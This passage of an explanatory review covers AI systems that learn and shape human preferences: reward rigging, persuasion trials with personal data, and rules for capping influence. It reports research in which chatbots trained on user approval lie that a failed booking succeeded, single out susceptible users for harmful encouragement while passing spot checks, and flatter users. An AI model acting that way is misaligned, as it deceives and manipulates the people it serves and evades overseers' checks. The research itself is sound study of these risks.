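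But letting people change the goal later is valuable, because they often notice mistakes only when they see a system act. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls it "clearly not optimal" to fix a reward function up front. It proposes that systems keep updating the function using people's feedback, answers to questions about outcomes the system is unsure of, and information from the environment. Each source gives the system more to learn from but could also let it affect what it learns. The counterfactual method protects the goal partly by ignoring what people say in response to the system, including their well-founded objections.

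Choosing a default is difficult for the same reason as choosing a baseline for a recommendation feed. An owner who had never switched the robot on might have written a goal without knowing what robots can do, or written nothing. Counterfactual answers are also hard to get right, as the simulations of feeds showed. An uninfluenceable learner with a poor model of the mother would be wrong about her answer, and might not ask her because it was already confident that it knew.

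*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes another remedy. The learner takes one action but asks people whether they approve of another, which it samples separately. If the action it takes corrupts their judgement, the inflated approval goes to the other action, so training doesn't systematically reward the corruption.

Designers can also limit what the learner may do. In an example from *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a program asks a user for a password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly. If the program can send any message, it can earn the reward by telling the user the password first, but if it can send only the request, it learns whether the user knows the password. Restricting it to one fixed message barely limits what it can learn here, because it needs only one question. The same restriction would limit a learner much more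 if it had to find out someone's views on a career.

### Fanatics and yes-men

A learner that could change its sources, instead of only choosing between them, would have more ways to get an easy goal. Armstrong says it could turn them into fanatics, who hold the values that are easiest for it to satisfy, or into yes-men, who agree to whatever it suggests. In the career example, a fanatical father would insist that banking was the only respectable profession. A yes-man father would say "banker" to a child who hoped to hear it and "doctor" to one who didn't.

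Armstrong considered a way to detect whether a learner is turning people into fanatics. Rescaling someone's rewards changes none of their choices, so it shouldn't change what an honest learner infers about them. Suppose designers multiplied the doctor's rewards by 20, so that medicine was worth 20 and banking still 10. A learner that had been turning parents into banking fanatics would now turn them into medicine fanatics. If the values people end up with depend on an arbitrary scale inside the learner, the learner is probably creating those values.

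The test doesn't catch a learner that makes yes-men, because yes-men are useful whatever the scale. The learner would produce the same agreeable father before and after the change, and he would endorse whichever career had become more rewarding. A yes-man is also a worse safeguard than a fanatic. People who disagree with a fanatic can at least see what he values, and he may resist the system when its plans change. A yes-man approves every change, so his approval provides no information. Training language models on users' approval creates a related incentive.

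The counterfactual method would remove the motive to create either. The learner's goal would depend on what the father would have said without its efforts, so changing his mind would not affect that goal.

### Learning without a reason to steer

An uninfluenceable learner can still gain from influencing people if doing so provides information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this with diagrams whose arrows show what can affect what. If a parent's answer can affect the learner's reward only through the learner's later decisions, the learner's only reason to influence the answer is to make it more informative about something else. It might ask the mother somewhere quiet to hear her correctly, but it would gain nothing by bribing her to say "banker".

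Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, built a learner that chooses its sources only for the information they provide. In one of their examples, it has to learn which conferences have the most relevant papers, and it can ask any of three professors to compare two types of paper. Application papers are worth 8 and theory papers 1. One professor nearly always picks the better type, one picks it about 52% of the time, and one answers at random. The learner weighs what it expects to learn from a professor against the downsides of asking, including losing the chance to collect reward in the meantime. Learners that chose when and whom to ask did better than simpler methods.

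This learner has no reason to look for a professor who will give it an easy goal, because it assumes that all of them share one set of values and differ only in accuracy. This is the case in the top row of the first table, with some noise added. But the assumption can be wrong. Freedman and colleagues note that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in studies that treated all feedback as coming from one teacher. If some of that disagreement reflects different values, the learner also chooses whose values count when it picks a teacher, even though it isn't trying to. Freedman and colleagues leave how to combine conflicting values to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

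These results matter to the strong claim, that the power to learn people's values is also the power to manipulate them, mainly because they separate power from motive. An uninfluenceable learner may be able to bribe a parent, but it has no reason to do so in order to change its goal. Learning people's values could therefore give a learner the power to manipulate them without giving it an incentive to. Designers could make use of this separation, but it holds only if people's values don't depend on what the learner does.

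It also leaves other motives for manipulation in place. A learner might mislead people to get information, as the observer that stages failures does, or manipulate them to achieve a goal that it can't change. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the paper, a reader imagines a learner whose reward is how much its teacher smiles. The learner can't alter this reward function, so the process is unriggable, but the learner still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The reader concludes that a safe design would need further constraints that treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the learner's environment.

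The condition about people's values is hard to meet. Much of the research on this problem uses assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes the person knows this function from the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change between rounds. But it scores each round by the person's preference in that round, so the score alone would not penalise an assistant for causing the change. If someone works out what they want only when a learner asks, the learner has no earlier answer to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one.

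Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a machine that plays an assistance game optimally would not rig its learning, because it treats the reward function as a fixed fact and its later beliefs must, on average, equal its starting beliefs. Armstrong's *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) replies that a fixed reward function can have the rigging built into it. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked first, but would want more if someone had already forced it on them. A machine that assumes people know their own values could explain both responses with a single reward function, which rewards "no heroin" if it asks first and "heroin" if it uses force first. If heroin is easier to supply than to withhold, the machine's best plan is to use force. It can follow this plan while updating its beliefs correctly and without changing the reward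 function. Shah agreed that bad starting assumptions could lead to bad behaviour, but regarded this as a different problem from rigging.

Forbidding the system to change what people want would also rule out harmless changes. Armstrong's example is someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI system argue mildly for trying strawberries, but nobody would let it force someone to take heroin until they loved it. Judging by the person's original tastes would rule out the strawberries, while judging by their later tastes would allow the heroin. To treat the two cases differently, the system needs a rule about which ways of changing someone are acceptable, and it can't learn that rule just by observing what the person wants before and after. Shah called people's learning of new preferences "a challenge that assistance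 games don't even come close to addressing".

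## Chatbots that use personal information to persuade

Knowing what a person values can make it easier to change their mind. A café owner who knows that a customer drinks tea because coffee keeps them awake can sell them decaffeinated coffee in one sentence, while an owner who doesn't know this might praise the coffee's flavour and fail to sell any. Chatbots increasingly have this sort of knowledge. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that Claude and ChatGPT let people enter their occupation, interests or values, and that assistants also store memories of users for use in later answers.

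To measure how much this knowledge adds, researchers must compare a chatbot that has it with the same chatbot without it. Comparing the chatbot with a human debater or a leaflet mixes the effect of personal information with everything else that makes a chatbot persuasive. Most of the trials also measure persuasion rather than manipulation, and persuasion can be entirely honest, as with the decaffeinated coffee.

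### Debates with and without personal details

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4, a model from 2023. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

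The table compares the odds that someone ended up agreeing more with their opponent to the odds when that opponent was a human who had no personal details about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Two equally persuasive debaters would have odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.81 to 1, so GPT-4 with personal details would be the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties.

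This result doesn't isolate the effect of the personal details, because it compares GPT-4 with them to a human without them. Giving GPT-4 the details raised the odds by 48.7% compared with GPT-4 without them (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). The original article reported this difference as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that to a calculation error and changed the p-value from .04 to .07. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from no benefit to more than double the odds.

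### What made political chatbots persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of personal information more precisely in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, they instructed 19 language models to persuade participants on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average.

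The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They added the person's starting opinion and stated reasons for it to the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that included this material and nine other details, such as age, ideology and political knowledge. Finally, they used the same information to choose between possible replies. The table compares the average effect of these methods with that of other changes.

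| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

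Personal information had the smallest effect, and no method of using it added more than one point. But for commercial models, choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness did not add much more than that. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them probably came from how OpenAI trained them after pretraining.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This helped even when the system had no information about the user, so a chatbot can become more persuasive by learning what works on people in general.

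The chatbots persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with an extra shift of 0.30 points, so using personal information had about the same effect as adding one or two claims. This comparison is rough, because telling a chatbot to use more facts can also change the conversation in other ways. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims, compared with 5.6 overall, and moved opinions by 15.9 points.

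Nobody can check 22 claims in a nine-minute chat, even though giving people facts is supposed to be the mark of rational persuasion. In those conversations, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% overall. The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Nobody measured how long the extra effect of personal information lasts. If it faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.43 points to less than 0.2 in a month.

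These models are now well behind the best ones, so the results are a better guide to which changes mattered in 2025 than to how persuasive chatbots are today. A more capable model might also make better use of what it knows about someone.

### Measuring manipulation

In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a chatbot used manipulative tactics and how much people changed. They measured both because a chatbot can change someone's mind without manipulating them, and its attempts at manipulation can fail. Participants in the UK, the US and India discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. The model secretly tried to steer them towards one option.

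Some participants talked to a version of the chatbot instructed to use tactics such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Others talked to a version that had only the hidden goal. A control group read cards that favoured one option. Afterwards, everyone could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the model usually changed people's beliefs and actions about equally with or without those instructions. Compared with the cards, the chatbot had the most effect on investments and the least on supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and disparaging other groups with more.

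The comparison with the cards can't show how much the manipulative tactics added, because the chatbot, unlike the cards, also answered questions. Neither version received personal information. Akbulut and colleagues leave manipulation tailored to vulnerable people for later research.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. As a defence, the interface labelled the manipulative tactics in each reply for some of them and explained what hidden incentive the tactics might serve. These people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim, which suggests that the influence worked largely because people did not recognise it. But they also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, so they may have started to discount everything it told them, including good advice.

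Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* summarizes studies of nearly 100,000 people by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. About 77,000 of them took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so the total isn't separate evidence about persuasion. Another 16,000 played games in which they had a reason to keep a secret from their conversation partner if it was an AI system. Gausen reports that AI systems were better than humans at extracting the secrets. A chatbot that can do this doesn't need a ready-made profile, because it can collect the information itself. Gausen suggests that it could then use this information to persuade people, but the overview doesn't include a trial of the two steps together.

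### Demographics, reasons and values

The trials disagree partly because they gave chatbots different kinds of information about people. Demographic details are often a poor guide to what would change someone's mind. Two retired teachers of the same age and party might both oppose a new housing estate, but if one objects to the traffic and the other to losing a wood, a promise of better roads would reassure only the first.

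Suppose that an argument about cost moves half of a population by 6 points and the other half by 2, and that an argument about fairness does the reverse. A chatbot that uses the same argument on everyone would move people by 4 points on average, while one that knows each person's values could choose the better argument each time and move them by 6. If a chatbot had only demographics to go on and chose the better argument 60% of the time, the average would be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. Knowing people's values would add 2 points, but knowing their demographics would add only 0.4. Neither would add anything if the same argument worked best on everyone.

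Consistent with this, the earlier *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to people's personal attributes were no more persuasive than its general ones. GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in each group believed, or the best arguments may have been the same for everyone. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the wrong profile were less persuasive than generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they expect later experiments to find an advantage from personalisation that their GPT-4 experiment did not.

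Demographics can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models people's opinions and the reasons behind them. But their comparison chatbot, which started without this information, could learn people's reasons during conversations that averaged seven turns. The figure of 0.43 therefore measures only the benefit of having information before the conversation starts. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. This may be partly because it could answer people's own objections, though the conversations also left room for more claims.

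Hackenburg and colleagues found that models changed people's minds less when told to connect their case to the audience's core moral values than when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models were also less persuasive when they asked people about their views at length before arguing.

A 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues used different information and found a larger effect. In it, messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this study with Hackenburg's results and attribute some of the disagreement to different definitions of personalisation.

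A chatbot could also respond to how someone feels at that moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with GPT-4 Turbo, another model from 2023. In half of the conversations, the model received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before people knew it was receiving this data, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data than when it didn't. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position when it had the data. Their opinions moved at least one point towards its position in 53% of the conversations with the data, compared with 26% of the others.

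After people learned that the chatbot could read these signals, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers found no clear evidence that the effect on opinions also shrank. People's ratings of how persuasive a chatbot is may therefore be a poor measure of how much it changes their minds.

But Wei and colleagues gave the model that received the signals extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. That model asked fewer questions because of the data, the instructions or both. Salvi and colleagues likewise told GPT-4 to use the personal details "astutely" when it had them. In both trials, the extra instructions could explain some of the effect.

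### Chatbots that remember earlier conversations

Most persuasion trials last minutes, but people may use the same chatbot for years. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots that gave relationship advice in five daily sessions, and analysed data from 992 people who completed all five. One chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, one received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and one received no personal information. None had instructions to persuade.

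People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. People whose chatbot had a memory did accept slightly more of its plausible suggestions. This result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, so it may not hold up.

After the first session, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised chatbot. The memory of the chatbot that had one was still empty, so it can't have caused this. The cause was probably the chatbot's instructions on how to personalise, which researchers could easily mistake for an effect of personal information.

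People also revealed more about themselves as the days went by. The number of disclosures rose faster when the chatbot had a memory, though people didn't report sharing more. If this result holds up, personalisation could lead to more personalisation, because a chatbot that uses what it knows about people would learn more about them.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a longer trial, which Gausen describes as lasting a month and involving 3,500 people. It varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a companion. People came to want its company more even as they enjoyed it less. *Tailored to you* reports that the trial also varied whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations. Access to them didn't affect how much people liked the chatbot or their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool. Neither trial tested whether a chatbot can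 more easily persuade people who see it as a friend.

### Approval as evidence and as a target

A chatbot can learn to influence people without being told to persuade them if its training rewards their approval. A thumbs-up is useful evidence of what someone wants as long as it depends on whether the answer helped them. But training that rewards the thumbs-up itself reinforces anything that produces one, including an answer that only makes people think it helped. The same incentive leads a riggable learner to create yes-men.

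*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. In one task, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot can see the error. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Their good feedback then showed only that they believed they had a ticket.

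In another task, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, often about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most approved of sound advice, but a small group approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise its members from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

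Suppose two users in 100 want encouragement and the rest want sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone earns two. A chatbot that can tell the users apart earns all 100. Training on approval therefore rewards a chatbot for learning who is susceptible, and someone who checks a random sample of its conversations will probably find nothing wrong.

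Williams and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, which worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about the ticket but learned to talk people out of travelling. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

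The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and the researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models of several sizes. Language models simulated the users, some of whom the researchers had designed to reward harmful answers. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but they don't measure how many real people would react this way.

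### When the chatbot cannot see who wants flattery

Hiding information about users prevents a chatbot from targeting people it can't identify, but this may not solve the problem. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what a chatbot does when it can't tell which users to target. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model from 2024, on conversations with simulated users and rewarded it for improving their mood. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from zero to 50%.

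They then gave the model 1,000 posts from the discussion site Reddit in which people described a conflict. Other members of the site had voted on whether each writer was at fault. Before training, the model sided with 34% of the writers judged at fault and 61% of the others. Training without any users who wanted validation left the share of at-fault writers it sided with almost unchanged. That share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the proportion of training users who wanted validation.

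The model could tell the two groups of writers apart as well as before, but it now sided more readily with both. Among writers at fault, asking the model to tell them if they were wrong barely reduced this effect. The rise was 11 points for those who asked and 13 for those who didn't.

When users' goals were visible during training, the model targeted particular users, as Williams and colleagues' models had. It sided with at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Hiding the goals led the model to flatter everyone, though more mildly, including people who had asked for the opposite.

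Zhang and colleagues also tested six models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. Five of them sided more often than the models they were based on with writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. This is weaker evidence, because the models differed in other ways too.

Commercial chatbots have had similar problems. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to serve people's well-being, notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering. It also cites reports of conversations in which a chatbot kept affirming a user's claims as they became more detached from reality.

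### Better service or greater exposure

The strongest argument for personal models is that a single model serves many people badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* gives the example of a system trained on a group in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. If the system learns to be direct, it fails the minority every time. A personal model could serve both groups, and explain an illness differently to a doctor and to a patient. The paper reports that personalised models score 15% to 30% higher than others on LaMP, a set of language tasks that depend on the user. Those scores measure how well a model fits someone, so they don't show whether it is good for them.

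Besides the risk that a system exploits someone's weak points, the paper describes a slower danger it calls preference laundering. Over many conversations, a system could shift what someone wants towards what profits its owner, then satisfy the new preference and appear to be serving that person. A system could also suit someone's current values so well that the person never reconsiders them.

The paper answers critics of personalisation by arguing that a single model for everyone is also a form of manipulation, because it imposes the majority's norms on everybody else. This stretches the word "manipulation" too far, since a model whose style doesn't suit someone may serve them badly without undermining their reasoning. A better reply is that a model shared by everyone can still flatter or mislead people, as Zhang and colleagues found, so refusing to personalise doesn't remove the danger.

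The paper proposes bounded personalisation, in which a model could freely adapt its style, tone and level of detail, would need safeguards when it adapted to someone's values or emotional state, and would have to keep the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone. The trials support requiring accuracy, since the most persuasive political chatbots relied on large numbers of claims, many of them wrong. But they give less support for letting models adapt their tone freely. Wei and colleagues instructed their chatbot to adapt its tone to the person's state, and people's opinions moved further when it did.

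Much of the danger depends on both what the chatbot knows and what its training rewards. A chatbot that knows someone is trying to stop drinking can leave bars out of its suggestions for the evening. If its training rewarded winning the user's approval, it might use the same knowledge to tell them that one drink would be fine. Deleting the information would prevent this tailored encouragement, but the chatbot would also start suggesting bars again.

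## Proposed limits on how far AI may change preferences

A rule that limits AI influence must distinguish acceptable changes in what people want from unacceptable ones. Asking the person isn't enough, because they may judge the change one way before it happens and the opposite way afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy videos. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He goes back to not wanting them if the system stops showing them.

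### Reward functions that change

Most methods for aligning AI systems assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it change. At each step t, the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and moods. The system takes an action a, and a transition rule T gives the probabilities of what follows, for the person as well as the world:

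(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ∼ T(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Every θ has its own reward function, R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), so the same event can have several scores. To decide what the system should do, somebody has to choose which scores count.

A video is worth −100 by Bob's original preferences and +100 by those of the conspiracy theorist. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 by both. The table gives the total value of showing him videos without a break.

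| Videos shown | By his preferences at each moment | By his original preferences | By his changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

Scoring each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment can reward the system for changing them, though it may seem respectful because he is the one living through it. Only the first video counts against the system, and from the third onwards, turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores higher than leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-run engagement implicitly use this objective, because each click reflects the person's preferences at the time.

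One alternative is to score every outcome by the preferences Bob started with. This protects him if the system starts interacting with him before he has seen a conspiracy video. If it starts afterwards, his initial preferences are already a conspiracy theorist's, and the system scores best by continuing to show him the videos and, if he loses interest, showing him another to win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Updating the system's record of his preferences every few months may not help, because Bob would sincerely repeat that he wants the videos.

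Serving a person's starting preferences can also favour changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He would never become one without encouragement, and once he did, he would hate it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although by then he would score every day at −10.

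No formula can settle these cases from the numbers alone. Suppose the −100 and +100 described a man who hates running until a coach gets him started, and who hates it again whenever the coach stops. The mathematics would be the same as in Bob's case, but many people would approve of the coach.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a rule for what the system should maximise. In the table, "inaction" means what would happen if the system did nothing. The last column shows how each rule applies to probes like the café's surcharges on tea.

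| Notion | What the system maximises | Where it goes wrong | Which probes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's score by the person's preferences at that moment | Converts Bob if it runs for three steps or more | Any that pay off later, even by changing tastes |
| Final reward | Everything, by the preferences the person ends up with | Converts Bob even if it runs for one step | Any, if the person ends up approving |
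| Initial reward | Everything, by the preferences they started with | Locks Bob in, pushes Derek into poetry | Those that reveal starting tastes |
| Natural shifts reward | Everything, by the preferences they would have had under inaction | Pushes Derek into poetry, and no credit for improving on the natural course | Those that reveal the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but preferences must develop exactly as under inaction | Often permits only inaction | Only those that leave tastes alone |
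| Myopic reward | The next step only, by current preferences | Still chooses clickbait, and can't plan | None that cost anything now |
| Privileged reward | Everything, by one set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and Derek's problem remains | Those that help to serve the chosen set |
| ParetoUD | No single score: a policy must do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction | Those that every possible version of the person would accept |

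Final reward uses only the preferences Bob has at the end, which seems sensible because people often judge an experience better in hindsight. But it ignores his earlier preferences, so once an AI has succeeded in changing what he wants, his new preferences justify the change. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on annotators' ratings, which can reward flattery as well as usefulness.

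Myopic reward removes the incentive to influence people gradually. Showing Bob the first video lowers reward by 100, and a one-step system doesn't count the later gains, so it doesn't try to influence him. Carroll and colleagues also study a simple class of models with two reward functions and no way back from the second. They prove that real-time reward will favour the change over a long enough period if life after it scores better on average than the best life without it. For example, if influencing someone lowers reward by 100 once and then raises it by 1 a day, the gains exceed the loss after 100 days. But a one-step system also ignores delayed harm, such as when clickbait gets a click now and erodes the person's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

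Short horizons also limit what an AI can learn. A surcharge on tea is worth imposing only because what the AI learns from it will be useful on later mornings. A learner that optimizes only for the current step would never choose a probe that made that step worse, so it would learn only from what it happened to see.

Carroll and colleagues named ParetoUD after Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". It considers only policies that score at least as high as inaction under every reward function, and selects one that no other such policy beats. This allows some influence. For example, speaking lessons pass if a shy student and the confident student they could become both think the lessons are better than none. The videos fail because they score below 0 under Bob's original preferences. The café's three surcharges reduce the drinker's total value by 7 units, so they would pass only if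 the learner's knowledge later added at least 7 units under every set of tastes the drinker might come to have.

A drawback of this rule is that a single dissenting version of a person can veto anything. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, and suggest asking whether to build the system at all if no option passes. That is a fair answer for a feed of conspiracy theories, but it doesn't suit a therapy chatbot, since someone deep in an unhealthy habit may dislike every way out of it.

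All of this assumes that the system already knows every reward function a person could have and how its actions would change which one the person has. Carroll and colleagues point out that this makes their conclusion stronger, because even a system that knew exactly what Bob wants now and what he would want after a video couldn't determine from that knowledge alone whether to show it to him.

It might help to know how people think their preferences should change, but they can't express this directly in the model because its reward functions score events. Bob might accept being argued into a belief but object to acquiring the same belief from a stream of videos.

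### A cap on influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, so the practical question is how much influence to permit. Their proposal of bounded influence compares a person's preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

Here d is a measure of distance. The designers require Δ(t) to stay below δ at every step and its sum over all steps to stay within a budget B.

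In the café with shifting tastes, for example, the drinker values tea 2.5 more than coffee, and each coffee reduces that gap by 0.4. The baseline is a café with no surcharges, where the drinker has tea every morning and the gap stays at 2.5. Let δ be 0.5 and B be 2.

| Morning | Surcharge | Choice | Gap with the learner | Gap at baseline | Δ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | coffee | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
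| 2 | 2 | tea | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | coffee | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The third surcharge breaks the limit of 0.5. A learner that respected the limit would have to stop after two mornings, because it couldn't rule out that a third surcharge would lead to another coffee. It would have narrowed the starting gap to between 2 and 4 instead of between 2 and 3, so the limit halves its precision. If tastes were steady, Δ would always be zero and the limit would allow any number of surcharges, however annoying they were.

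The budget is less intuitive because the running total can keep growing after the learner has stopped. If the drinker's new taste lasts, Δ stays at 0.8 and the total reaches 2.4 on the fourth morning. A lasting change, however small, will eventually use up any fixed budget, while a larger one that wears off may not. It could be sensible to limit lasting changes more strictly, but designers would have to set B for a particular length of time.

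Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far someone is from the baseline at each moment. The drinker moved by 0.4 on the third morning, which is under the limit of 0.5, but the two coffees together moved the drinker more than 0.5 from the baseline.

Averages create a more serious loophole. Suppose a feed moves half of its users two points to the left and the other half two points to the right. If the designers apply the formula across all users, the average doesn't change, so Δ is zero even though the feed has polarised everyone. Comparing the whole spread of preferences would close this loophole. Carroll and colleagues do this in their definition of influence, which says that a policy influences people if it changes the probabilities of any course their preferences might take.

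The baseline also determines what counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice open, but suggest that minimal intervention might suit some settings and a human tutor might suit education. If a tutor would have raised a pupil's interest in algebra by 3 points, a program that also raises it by 3 has no influence by this measure, and one that leaves it unchanged has an influence of 3. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline works badly for someone with an addiction, because changing the course the addiction would take then counts as influence.

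Bounded influence is one of five constraints in their proposal. Another, epistemic integrity, requires that the beliefs behind someone's preferences not become less accurate on average. This would rule out staged failures at the lunch stalls but allow a surcharge that the drinker can see. A third, reflective endorsement, requires that people not regret the course they took when they look back from the end. On its own, this would have the same weakness as final reward, because Bob would not regret the change once he had been converted.

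### Measuring a change without causing one

Enforcing the cap requires knowing what the person wants now and what they would have wanted at baseline, but nobody can observe either. Kanwal and Tran say that the system would have to infer preferences from behaviour, feedback and language. They also review evidence that asking people about their preferences helps to form them, and conclude that eliciting preferences is itself an intervention. The system may therefore have to influence a person's preferences to check whether it has exceeded the cap.

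In the café, the learner that stopped after two mornings is 0.4 from the baseline, within its limit of 0.5. But it has learned only that the gap began somewhere between 2 and 4, a range four times as wide as the limit. To confirm that it was within 0.5, it would need finer measurements, and any surcharge it tried that exceeded the gap would cause another coffee and raise the true distance to 0.8, which is over the limit.

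A café with many customers could get around this by assigning people at random to the learner or the baseline, then showing each person one randomly chosen surcharge at the end. Each choice would reflect the person's taste before the surcharge could change it, and the café could estimate the average gap from the share of each group that still bought tea at each price. The test would still lead some people to buy coffee, but showing each person only one surcharge is a small intervention.

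So the circularity is harder to avoid for an individual than for a group, because random assignment shows only the average change. A cap for each person would have to rely on a predictive model, and the trials on simulated feeds showed that such models can be badly wrong about how a person's preferences change. A regulator could protect people from these errors by setting the limit well below the level that worries it, but that would also rule out more probes.

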